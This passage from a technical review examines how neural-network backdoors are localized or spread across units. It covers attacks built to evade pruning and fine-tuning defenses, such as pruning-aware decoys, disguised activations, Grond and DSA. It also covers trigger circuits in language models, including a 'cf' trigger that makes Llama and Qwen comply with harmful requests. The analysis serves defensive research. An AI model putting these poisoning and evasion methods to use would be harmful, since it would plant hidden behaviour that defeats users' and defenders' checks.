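The smaller the weights are at the start, the more they grow before the network fits the poisoned examples, and the more concentrated the trigger response becomes. If the weights start large, as they may in a pretrained model, the network can fit those examples by changing each unit slightly. The change in a unit's contribution is then proportional to c², and the 99 mediocre units together account for 96% of the total change.

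The last row shows what happens when the incoming weights also turn toward the trigger, as they do in an actual two-layer linear network. By the time the best unit has grown 100-fold, the outgoing weight of a unit with c = 0.5 has grown 75-fold, and that unit is almost perfectly aligned too. The response ends up along a single direction but is spread over every unit in the layer. In a real network, the clean task constrains the same weights and may stop most units from turning, but the model can't show whether it does. The model therefore illustrates how concentration can arise, but it hasn't been shown to describe what happens in trained trojans.

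Theoretical results for nonlinear networks also concern directions more than units. In a toy example with 50 neurons from *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), the neurons first turn toward a few directions and then grow. The resulting first-layer weights are approximately low-rank, so they use few directions, but many neurons can share each one. *Compressive Sensing* describes the extension to networks with more than two layers as largely open.

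### Rich and lazy training

Researchers call the two kinds of training in the table rich and lazy. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) describes lazy training as staying close to a linear approximation of the starting network, with very small changes to the weights. In rich training, the network's internal features change substantially. According to *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), small starting weights lead to hidden units that mirror the structure of the task, while large ones lead to high-dimensional codes that mix many variables.

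Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, use a simple network in which each hidden unit handles one input. Among the solutions that fit the data, rich training finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and lazy training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the 100-unit layer with fixed directions, minimizing the sum of absolute values puts the entire response on the best unit, while minimizing the sum of squares puts 4% of it there.

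Even rich training doesn't guarantee compactness. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two hidden neurons, each of which could learn the whole task. If one neuron learns the task before the other starts learning, the other stays inactive. Otherwise they share the task. The outcome depends on how much larger each neuron's initial outgoing weight is than its incoming weights, and on how this imbalance differs between the two neurons. Jarvis and colleagues could also produce specialized or shared units in larger networks by choosing the starting weights.

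Fine-tuning a pretrained model can be rich or lazy. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that small learning rates keep a model near its pretrained features, while large ones push it toward the rich regime. Anguita and colleagues show that the relative size of the weights in different layers also matters. In image classifiers pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two more, rescaling the weights could make fine-tuning compress the last layer's activity into fewer dimensions. A backdoor inserted by fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily spread out.

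None of these experiments involved a trigger. Seddik and Seddik connect the two training regimes to backdoors by comparing how strong a trigger the attacker needs in each. In their one-neuron model, poisoning 100 times less data requires a trigger 10 times as strong under lazy training, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the rich regime, where the neuron can learn a feature. In high dimensions, a fixed random feature is nearly perpendicular to the trigger and barely responds to it, whereas a trained feature turns toward it. In experiments on three image datasets, a weaker trigger was enough in the rich regime at every poisoning rate. This suggests that an attacker with little poisoned data and a faint trigger depends on the kind of training that builds a dedicated detector.

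### How clean data can create a backdoor

How easy a trigger is to learn also depends on the rest of the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labeled 7, together with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified only 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, this rose to 60.5%. The rate for unpatched images stayed at or below 0.3%.

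Without the added images, the network learned a cruder rule and also classified 83.5% of unpatched images of 0 to 4 as 7. The poisoned labels fit the rule "these digits are sevens" as well as "the patch means seven", and only clean images of the same digits rule out the first. Adding more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead did not help.

The effect was starker in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

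They explain this with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients. The share of the behavior that the fit attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + b/nₚ + b/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and b express how strongly the penalty resists attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. The task is the more prominent feature, so a is much smaller than b. With the illustrative values a = 50 and b = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%, and adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 76%. The model has limits: it can't explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough on their own for another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

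Ordinary image poisoning provides this contrast automatically, because the training set contains many clean images of the same classes with their correct labels. The network needs the trigger to predict flipped labels, but it can predict correct labels from the rest of the image and ignore the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues also measured activations in two of the German models. They defined a German direction as the average change in the original model's activations when they added the instruction to answer in German. In a model trained on poisoned lists alone, prompts with Michael's name shifted the activations by 100 along this direction, and prompts with other names shifted them by 51. In a model trained on the mixture, his name produced a shift of 600, while the instruction itself caused a change with a total length of 736. Other names moved the activations almost at right angles to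 the German direction. Training with contrasting data had made the shift much larger and dependent on Michael's name. The direction existed before the poisoning, so fine-tuning only had to connect a name to it. These measurements don't show how many neurons carry the shift.

The optimizer can affect whether a behavior becomes conditional at all. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on archaic bird names, which can make a model write like someone from the 19th century, and again used Michael as the trigger. With plain stochastic gradient descent, 8.8% of answers to Michael and 10.1% of answers to control prompts were in the old-fashioned style. With AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, the rate was between 16.0% and 80.5% with Michael and at most 5.0% without it. The runs with plain gradient descent may have trained too little. If they trained enough,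 the same poisoned data can produce a backdoor under one training algorithm and none under another, as we would expect from the training explanation.

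## Can an attacker make a backdoor survive pruning?

An attacker who controls training can make a backdoor survive pruning, as Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 in the paper that introduced their pruning defense. But a backdoor that survives pruning is not necessarily spread across many neurons. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), removal methods often rely on a backdoor sitting in a few neurons. The defender must be able to find those neurons and remove them without hurting performance on the clean task. An attacker can therefore put the backdoor in neurons that the clean task needs, disguise the backdoor neurons so that the defender prunes others, or spread the backdoor across so many neurons that removing a few does not disable it.

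The layer of 100 units can illustrate all of these. In each column of the table, the trigger raises the target score by 10.

| | Shared with the clean task | Disguised | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by the trigger | 10 in one unit that the clean task needs | 0.01 in one unit, 0.1 in 99 units that the score ignores | 1 in each of 100 units |
| Weight of each unit that affects the score | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
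| Effective count of units, N | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Rise left after pruning the most influential unit | 0, but clean accuracy suffers | 0 | 9.9 |

In the disguised case, deleting one unit stops the backdoor, but the trigger changes that unit's activation less than any other's, so a defender who ranks units by TAC would prune it last. The effective count is also almost the same as in the spread case. An even pattern of TAC is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is distributed, and so is a failed pruning defense. A better test is to delete units in order of their influence on the triggered output, then record how many must be deleted before the backdoor fails and how much clean accuracy drops.

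### Sharing units with the clean task

The pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues targets a defender who prunes dormant units. The attacker trains a network on clean data, removes the units that clean inputs leave dormant, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data. This forces the backdoor into units that the clean task already uses. If the smaller network can't learn both tasks, the attacker restores a unit and tries again. The user expects a network of the original size, so the attacker puts the removed units back, with lower biases to keep them dormant. The defender prunes these decoy units first and leaves the backdoor in place.

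Clean and triggered inputs together activated only about 3% of the last convolutional layer in the traffic-sign network (roughly 8 of 256 channels) and about 15% in the speech network (roughly 38 of 256). In the face recognizer, about 84% of the layer stayed dormant on both kinds of input.

Pruning then did little good. Attack success on the face recognizer didn't fall until clean accuracy was already below 23%. For the speech network, the defender could still bring attack success down to 13%, but this lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when pruning against the ordinary backdoor. The traffic-sign backdoor kept a high success rate while clean accuracy fell. Before pruning, the attack worked nearly as well as the ordinary one, with about the same success rate on faces and speech, and 90% instead of 99% on traffic signs.

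If anything, these backdoors are more localized than ordinary ones. In the traffic-sign layer, the effective count N is at most about eight. But the same units now also serve the clean task. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways for a unit to do both jobs. The trigger could suppress units that clean inputs activate, or the backdoor could depend on how strongly a unit fires. For example, a unit might fire at 3 for an ordinary speed limit sign and at 10 for a sticker, and a later unit might respond only to values above 5.

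Sharing units with clean inputs makes the backdoor vulnerable to fine-tuning, because clean data activates those units and training on it can change them. When Liu and colleagues pruned the networks and then fine-tuned them, the success rate of the pruning-aware attack fell to 0% for faces, 0% for speech and 37% for traffic signs, where any misclassification counts as a success. On the speech network, the ordinary attack still succeeded 2% of the time after the same treatment, so the decoys gave the attacker no advantage there.

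Their explanation is that pruning removes only the decoys and fine-tuning then removes the backdoor. This can't fully explain the result, because fine-tuning alone left the speech backdoor with a 52% success rate. Removing units that are inactive on every clean input doesn't change the network's output on those inputs or the gradients of the other weights, so fine-tuning should give much the same result with or without the decoys. The defender probably pruned some of the shared units as well.

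A data poisoner may be able to get a similar overlap without controlling training. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses. The defender pruned the next-to-last layer, starting with the least active units, until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. Attack success didn't change in three of the tested dataset-network combinations and fell by at most 28 points in the others, though the biggest drops had large standard errors. The paper's explanation is that correctly labeled poison makes the network learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use.

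The result shows that the backdoor's units are not dormant, but it is less certain that the clean task needs them. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 12 attacks, the clean-label attack LC survived fine-pruning, but CLP stopped it and kept clean accuracy at 91%. The LC backdoor therefore used units that were active on clean images but that the network didn't need to classify them. *Temporal Poisoning* also predicts that fine-tuning after pruning would restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor, although it didn't apply that step. In Liu and colleagues' networks, by contrast, fine-tuning defeated the shared backdoor.

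### Disguising the backdoor units

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) attacked a defense that reconstructs a likely trigger, compares each unit's average activation on clean and triggered images, and prunes the units with the largest difference. They made the test harder for their attack by giving the defender the real trigger.

Their first attack starts from an ordinary backdoored network. The attacker runs the defense on it to find the backdoor units, then retrains the network to minimize

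L(f(x), y) + λ · R(z, z*)

L is the usual classification loss on clean and triggered images. R is the mean squared difference between a late layer's activations z and targets z*. The target for most units is the activation they had before, but for the backdoor units it is a tiny fraction of that. λ sets how much R counts relative to L. Later weights have to amplify the backdoor units' small activations to keep the classification loss low.

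In one network trained on German traffic signs, pruning removed the ordinary backdoor completely and lowered accuracy by about 8%. After the retraining, the defense pruned clean units first. Accuracy collapsed, and attack success rose because losing the clean signals made the backdoor signal relatively stronger.

This roughly matches the disguised column of the table. The added term is meant to keep the same pathways and only make their activations smaller, so a small group of units probably still carries the backdoor. Pruning that group on its own would have settled whether it does, but Tan and Shokri didn't try this. The example also exposes a weakness of TAC. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, one can divide a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiply its outgoing weights by 1,000 without changing the function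 the network computes. This cuts the unit's TAC by a factor of 1,000 but leaves its influence the same.

The second attack is more general. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the activations whether an image contains the trigger, while the classifier learns to prevent this. The classifier minimizes

L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D

where L_D is the discriminator's loss. Ideally, clean and triggered images would end up with the same distribution of activations.

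The activations for triggered and clean images can't match completely, though, because later layers receive only these activations and must assign nearly all triggered images to one class while dividing clean images among ten. At best, triggered images can look like clean images of the target class in this layer. Adding the trigger to a picture of a cat would then shift every unit that separates cats from the target class. The shift might be large and involve many units, but it would be the same shift that distinguishes the two classes in a clean network. If a few units early in the network detect the trigger and start this change, a measurement in a late layer will miss them.

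The discriminator worked less well against pruning than the targeted version did. Pruning could still remove the backdoor completely from a CIFAR-10 network, but only by reducing accuracy to 20%, where random guessing would give 10%. Resisting pruning also took over 30 times as much training as evading two defenses that filter poisoned examples out of the training data.

Tan and Shokri had planned to use two more combinations of network and dataset, but pruning failed there even against the ordinary backdoor. In one of them, accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone. The trigger was a simple white square in the corner of the image, and the defender knew what it was. Tan and Shokri left these networks out of the pruning comparison, since there was no working defense to defeat. The excluded networks may be more informative about localization than the ones they kept. Either the late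 layer of an ordinary backdoored network can mix the trigger response with the clean task, or the difference in average activation is a poor guide to which units matter.

### Suppressing prominent channels during training

After comparing the 12 other attacks, Xu and colleagues built Grond to spread the backdoor across channels. Grond combines an unusual trigger with a training step that suppresses prominent channels, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse.

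The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that pushes almost any image toward the target class. The attacker computes it on a separate, clean network f by looking for the pattern δ that minimizes the average of

ℓ(f(x + δ), t)

where ℓ is the classification loss and t is the target class, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. The pattern consists of features that a clean network already associates with the target class. The attacker adds it to training images of that class and leaves their labels correct. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the training set in this way means putting the trigger on half the images of the target class.

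The suppression step, which Xu and colleagues call adversarial backdoor injection, uses CLP's pruning criterion during the attacker's own training. After each pass through the training data, the attacker computes the Lipschitz bound of every channel. If a channel's bound is far above the average for its layer, the attacker replaces its weights with the layer's mean weights rather than zeros, which kept the network from training properly. Repeating this as training continues disrupts any backdoor that relies on a few prominent channels, so training has to produce a less conspicuous one.

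Grond's success rate with no defense was 98.04% on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. It averaged 91.71% after the four pruning defenses and 93.44% after five fine-tuning defenses, and clean accuracy stayed around 92% after both kinds. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the success rate averaged 86.61% after pruning and 84.82% after fine-tuning.

A high success rate could come from the trigger instead of the suppression step. AdvDoor, one of the 12 earlier attacks, is a useful comparison because Xu and colleagues gave it the same trigger and target class. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, after each defense.

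| Defense | AdvDoor | Grond |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 98.69 | 99.73 |
| ANP | 28.83 | 94.01 |
| CLP | 6.13 | 87.89 |
| RNP | 44.60 | 85.22 |
| **Average after pruning** | 44.56 | 91.71 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.68 | 94.28 |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning that targets large weights) | 1.23 | 80.07 |
| I-BAU (training against perturbations that mislead the network) | 16.99 | 93.92 |
| FST (fine-tuning that moves the features away from their old values) | 99.99 | 99.92 |
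| BTI-DBF(U) (unlearning a reconstructed trigger) | 100 | 99.00 |
| **Average after fine-tuning** | 57.38 | 93.44 |

Three of the nine defenses stop neither Grond nor AdvDoor, so the trigger alone is enough to defeat them. Grond's advantage comes from the other six. Its lead under CLP is expected, because the attacker trained against CLP's criterion, the Lipschitz bound. The results for ANP and RNP are more informative, because Grond survives both far better than AdvDoor does even though neither method uses that bound.

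Xu and colleagues also added the suppression step to their other attacks and tested the resulting models against ANP. The step helped BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend most. The gain was small for WaNet, IAD and Bpp, which change the image only slightly. This fits their suggestion that nearly invisible triggers depend on prominent internal features. If so, an attacker who suppressed those features too much would lose the backdoor.

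The result also depends on the trigger. When random noise replaced the adversarial pattern, the backdoor hardly formed, and the success rate was 1.28%. With a small picture of a car as the trigger, the success rate was 71% to 100% after CLP, depending on the labels and target class. It was only 7% to 31% after FT-SAM, so resisting CLP is evidently easier than resisting both.

Triggers that resemble adversarial examples can fool networks that have no backdoor, but this seems to explain little of the attacks' success in the main experiments. AdvDoor's success rate fell to 1.23% after FT-SAM, so its pattern barely fools a ResNet-18 once that defense has removed the backdoor. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist such perturbations, raised the network's accuracy under ordinary adversarial attack from 4% to 62% but left Grond's success rate at 89.69%, so the network had learned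 the trigger.

### Is Grond's backdoor distributed?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the suppression step spreads the backdoor across the whole network. They measured TAC after suppression and found no channels that stood out as some had in the earlier attacks. But they measured only 512 channels in the layer before the classifier. By that layer, a successful trigger has to make the image look like the target class, so the shift should involve the units that represent that class. A small trigger detector in an earlier layer could therefore produce the same result.

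Xu and colleagues also pruned the channels with the highest TAC. This had stopped the earlier attacks with little loss of clean accuracy, but against Grond it damaged clean accuracy. They take this as support for spreading, but they also describe it as a failure to separate backdoor neurons from benign ones, which is sharing rather than spreading. The pruning-aware attack of 2018 would produce a similar result with eight channels.

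Another adaptive defense added random noise to the weights and biases of the normalization layers. Attack success stayed above 96% even when the noise had lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 84%. The backdoor is robust to this noise, but the experiment can't show how many units it needs, because the noise hits all units at once. A backdoor that relies on one strongly responding unit might survive as well as one that relies on a hundred weak ones.

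The suppression rule, which uses CLP's threshold of three standard deviations above the layer's mean, forces a backdoor to spread only to a limited extent. Suppose that m of a layer's n channels share one high value and the rest share one low value. The high ones are then √((n − m)/m) standard deviations above the mean, no matter how high they are. In a layer of 512 channels, this is 3.01 for m = 51 and 2.97 for m = 52, so the rule would reset a group of 51 equally prominent channels but leave a group of 52 untouched. The rule therefore prevents a backdoor from depending on a few outliers in one layer, but it doesn't force the backdoor into more than about a tenth of that layer's channels or make it spread across the whole network.

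Even this holds only for prominence as measured by the Lipschitz bound. A channel can have a modest bound and large outgoing weights, as in Tan and Shokri's attack. The results for ANP and RNP make this kind of disguise less likely to explain all of Grond's resistance, since ANP scores units by the effect of perturbing them and RNP by how the network recovers from unlearning. Some mixture of sharing and moderate spreading fits the evidence best. Finding the proportions would require using the real trigger to search each layer for the smallest set of channels whose removal stops the backdoor, then checking what those channels do on clean images.

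The suppression step made less difference with larger images and a newer network. On 200 ImageNet classes in InceptionNeXt, Grond's success rate averaged 92.21% after FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP, while AdvDoor, which has no suppression step, averaged 86.74%. After CLP alone, AdvDoor was at 100% and Grond at 93.83%. CLP failed in that network even without the suppression step, so the step can't be what defeated it. The earlier reassurance about the trigger doesn't apply here either, since AdvDoor kept a 98.90% success rate after FT-SAM. On German traffic signs with ResNet-18, the step again made a large difference, with Grond at 86.44% and AdvDoor at 45.62%.

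An ablation on CIFAR-10 helps explain the ImageNet result. Xu and colleagues trained InceptionNeXt with Grond's trigger but without suppression, and CLP still left the attack success rate at 96.57%. CLP could stop the same kind of attack in ResNet-18. Both models were trained on small images in ten classes, so CLP probably failed because of InceptionNeXt's architecture or the way it was trained. Suppression did matter against FT-SAM, which cut the success rate in InceptionNeXt to 2.37% without suppression but only to 92.02% with it.

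Suppression alone does not make a backdoor durable. Survival also depends heavily on which architecture the attacker used to compute the trigger, how the poisoned images are labeled, and how many there are, so no single number can summarize the method's strength. In a small InceptionNeXt with the suppression step in place, the backdoor's success rate after FT-SAM was 90.14% when the attacker had computed the trigger on the same architecture and 2.17% when the attacker had computed it on ResNet-18. Both backdoors had worked more than 90% of the time before the defense. When Xu and colleagues relabeled the poisoned images at a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoor had a 100% success rate after CLP, but FT-SAM removed it completely. At 0.5%, the relabeled version survived both defenses.

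Transformers have no channels of this kind, so Xu and colleagues treated each attention head as a unit and halved the weights of the most prominent heads. The backdoors kept success rates of at least 85% after three fine-tuning defenses. The study did not test pruning on these models or include versions without the suppression step, so the results provide little evidence of where the backdoor is located.

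Tajalli and colleagues, who include Xu, retrained Grond in 2026 and got weaker backdoors. Before any defense, the success rate was 92.9% in the best of four settings and 58.7%, 76.3% and 60.2% in the others. DFST, which also requires control of training, reached at least 99.5% in all four. They warn that an attack can appear to leave little trace inside the network simply because it failed to implant a strong backdoor. This is a partial replication by an overlapping team, and it concerns how well Grond works more than how widely its backdoor spreads through the network.

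### Surviving pruning with poisoned data alone

Grond's suppression step requires control of training. Xu and colleagues also tried to get the same effect by changing only the data. They put the trigger on some images of the other classes, with correct labels, to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. With many such images, the backdoor didn't form. With very few, the backdoor reached a 90.78% success rate, but CLP cut this to 5.84%. No setting in between worked either.

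*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) reports more success with an attack called DSA. The attacker alters and relabels training images but has no access to the training process. The trigger is different for every image because a generator network takes the image as input and produces a faint perturbation to match.

Their starting point is a formula for an ideal classifier trained on the poisoned data. Let p(x) be the density of clean images at a point x, q(x) the density of triggered images, and ρ the share of the data that the attacker has poisoned. If m(x) is the probability that a clean image at x belongs to the target class, the ideal classifier assigns that class the probability

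[(1 − ρ) · p(x) · m(x) + ρ · q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) · p(x) + ρ · q(x)]

Suppose ρ is 1% and m(x) is zero. Where clean and triggered images are equally dense, the classifier gives the target class a probability of 1%, and the trigger fails. Where triggered images are 1,000 times denser, the probability is 91%. The attacker therefore trains the generator to move images into regions where clean images are rare. This helps clean accuracy, because the poison hardly affects the regions where clean images are common. It should also make the backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning, since the defender has few clean examples near the triggered ones.

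The fine-tuning results support this last point. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, DSA kept an 87.8% success rate after FST, while none of the six attacks in the main comparison kept more than 13.8%. DSA's success rate after FST ranged from 31.5% to 100% across four datasets and three poisoning rates.

Wang and colleagues then tested two pruning defenses on CIFAR-10. When they pruned dormant filters, DSA kept working until almost all 512 were gone and clean accuracy had collapsed. They infer that the backdoor is distributed across the entire network. But dormancy pruning removes the most active filters last, so a backdoor that used five very active filters the clean task also needed would give the same result. Pruning a single group of 512 filters also can't show what happens in the rest of the network.

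The other defense, RNP, pruned almost nothing at any threshold, though it neutralized all the other attacks in the comparison. Wang and colleagues call this complete immunity. RNP did fail, but it removed so little that the result doesn't show how many units the backdoor needs. Clean accuracy in this experiment was 95%, about four points higher than they report for the DSA networks elsewhere, so the pruning results may come from a different training run.

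A trigger that varies from image to image isn't enough to defeat pruning. IAD also generates a new trigger for each image, yet all four pruning defenses in Xu and colleagues' comparison stopped it. DSA's protection must therefore depend more on where the triggered images land than on their variety. How well the generator is trained also matters. When Wang and colleagues used a weaker clean classifier to design the trigger, the backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time before any defense. After the feature layers were fine-tuned, its success rate was 12.9%, compared with 78.7% for the strongest classifier they tried. The theory treats the victim as an ideal classifier and doesn't model its units, so it doesn't predict how many units will respond to the trigger.

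### Success rates after a defense

Ordinary backdoors sometimes survive pruning too, which is another reason not to conclude that a backdoor is spread across the network just because it survived. *TARE* (2026), a re-examination of backdoor defenses, tested a version of ANP that prunes a fixed 20% of the units. It removed an ordinary blended backdoor from five of eight networks and destroyed two of the eight. The paper's main version of ANP instead prunes as much as it can without losing more than two points of accuracy. Small implementation details also mattered, such as whether the search starts from fresh random noise each time. Another defense needs a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher, and the first teacher still contained the backdoor because its learning rate was too low.

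Fine-tuning results can differ just as much between laboratories. Xu and colleagues found that a Blend backdoor still had a 100% success rate after FST, while Wang and colleagues measured 2.1% with the same architecture (ResNet-18), dataset (CIFAR-10) and poisoning rate (5%). The blended patterns may have differed, but neither attack was built to resist the defense.

A low success rate can also mislead, because part of a backdoor may survive even when its original trigger rarely works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* applied two defenses, BAN and NAD, to ResNet-18 networks with four standard backdoors. Afterwards, the original triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time, but alternative triggers, which the attacker computes from the network's internal features, still produced the target class 63% to 87% of the time. Part of the original mechanism may have survived, but computed perturbations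 can also fool a network that never had a backdoor, so these rates should be compared with those from the same search on a clean network.

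## How localized are backdoors in language models?

In two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, researchers stopped a backdoor by switching off less than half a percent of the neurons. That looks at least as localized as the backdoors in image classifiers. But in another model of the same size, none of the early parts that process the trigger accounts for more than about 3% of the trigger's effect. These results are compatible because the experiments examined different parts of the models and measured different things.

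### Heads, layers and circuits

A language model splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector of activations for each token's position. It updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. An 8-billion-parameter model typically has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

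A circuit is a set of parts that together produce some behavior. To test whether the behavior needs a part, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its output on some other input. Activation patching tests whether the part is enough. A common score for patching a part's triggered output into an untriggered run is

recovery = (patched − untriggered) / (triggered − untriggered)

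where each term is the model's preference for the attacker's output over the normal one. A recovery of 100% means that the patched part alone restored the full effect of the trigger.

### Triggers that switch the language

The most closely studied backdoors in language models are in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German.

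In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same token length, to avoid singling out parts of the model that react to any Latin. They patched one layer and position at a time and found that information about the trigger emerges in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers and usually gathers at the trigger's last token. But in the smallest model, the German trigger's signal first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

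They then patched one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct next token in French or German. At most about ten heads stood out in any model, most of them in later layers. They also ranked the heads without using triggers, by comparing prompts in French, German, Italian or Spanish with prompts in English. The top ten heads for a trigger and the top ten for its language shared three to six heads. Two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 on average.

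Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers co-opt components the model already uses for language. The overlap between the two rankings supports this for the later stages of the computation. But both rankings score heads higher for promoting French or German text, so a head that helps write French could rank high in both regardless of how the model recognized the trigger.

Ablating the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these two models have redundant pathways for French because their training data contained so much of it. If so, the heads can push a model toward French even though it can predict French text without them.

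A follow-up, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined how the early layers of the 8-billion-parameter model assemble the French trigger. Patching any one of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered at most about 3% of the effect, and patching the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. The heads seem to detect each Latin word separately and then add up the results. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% when the words were reversed, but scrambling the tokens within and across words usually broke it.

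Later parts of the circuit look more concentrated. Patching the MLP in the last layer recovered 62% of the effect. But the experiment replaced the MLP's whole output, which thousands of neurons produce, so the experiment doesn't show that only a few neurons are involved. Corrupting the vector at the last position in any layer removed about 95% or more of the effect. This is partly because the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so its last token was also the position from which the model predicts the next word. The vector has 4,096 entries, and corrupting all of them could make the model write nonsense.

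The choice of untriggered input can also change where a trigger seems to form. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the untriggered run had random noise in place of the trigger, but 47% when it had common English words. The noise had often made the model produce garbage, so later heads had nothing sensible to combine with the restored signal. Results for later layers hardly changed.

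*LLM Forensics* tested the same models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in the attention and MLP outputs fired on all the triggered prompts and none of the comparison text. Turning those features off rarely stopped the model from switching to French, so a feature can detect the trigger perfectly without being a useful place to remove the backdoor. By contrast, turning off selected features in the residual stream at the same layer cut the share of French outputs from 82% to 3%.

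### Small circuits found by optimization

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for backdoor circuits among the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They count each output of a weight matrix as a neuron, in both attention and the MLPs. They inserted three backdoors by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. A three-word phrase made the model refuse requests, the letters "cf" made it comply with harmful ones, and rewriting a news story as poetry made it mislabel the topic.

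The search gives every neuron two on-off switches. One set of switches defines a cleaned model, which should behave normally whether or not the trigger is present. The other defines a backdoor circuit, which should produce the attacker's output on triggered inputs and fail to reproduce the model's normal output on clean ones. If c is 1 for a neuron in the cleaned model and b is 1 for a neuron in the backdoor circuit (and each is 0 otherwise), the search adds a penalty for that neuron of

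c·b + 0.5·(1 − c) + 5·b

It is therefore best to keep the cleaned model nearly complete and the backdoor circuit as small as possible. The table shows the search results. In each case, the backdoor circuit had an attack success rate of 100% with every other neuron switched off.

| Backdoor | Model | Neurons removed from the cleaned model | Attack success before and after removal | Neurons in the backdoor circuit |
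|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (phrase) | Llama | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 1.7% |
| Refusal (phrase) | Qwen | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Harmful answers ("cf") | Llama | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful answers ("cf") | Qwen | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Wrong label (poetry) | Llama | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Wrong label (poetry) | Qwen | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 1.2% |

The removals are good evidence that these backdoors depend on a small share of the neurons, because more than 99.5% of the model keeps running. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 68.8% to 67.2% after the refusal backdoor was removed. Checking general ability matters because the search can also stop an attack by breaking the model. In a version that didn't force the switches to be fully on or off during training, attack success fell to zero, but so did the model's score on math problems.

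A small percentage of neurons can still be a large number. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 450,000 neurons in its MLPs alone, so 0.42% is at least 1,900. By comparison, removing 41 units stopped a BadNets backdoor in ResNet-18. Yu and colleagues had to remove 3.61% of attention heads, or about 37 of 1,024, to cut the refusal backdoor's success rate to 6.6%. The poetry backdoor was harder to remove from Llama than the others and still worked 30% of the time on news stories from a different dataset.

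### Why a sufficient circuit proves less

The small backdoor circuits are weaker evidence of localization than the removals. Suppose a trigger raises each of 100 units by 1, and the model gives the attacker's output when the total reaches 5. Any five units are enough, so there are about 75 million minimal circuits. A search that penalizes each unit it keeps will return one of these circuits and classify the other 95% of the layer as unnecessary. But the backdoor still works after any 95 units are removed, so a defender would have to remove 96 units to stop it, not just the five in the circuit.

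The search could also build a circuit that the full model doesn't use. Choosing which of several hundred thousand neurons to keep is a form of training, and Yu and colleagues trained the switches directly to produce the attacker's output. Running the same search on the model before poisoning would show how much of the circuit comes from the search.

Their figures suggest that the two kinds of circuit differ. They argue that the refusal backdoor is separate from normal abilities because its circuit and the cleaned model share only 1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen. But the circuit contains only about 1.7% of Llama's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen's, so nearly every neuron in it is also in the cleaned model, where the backdoor no longer works.

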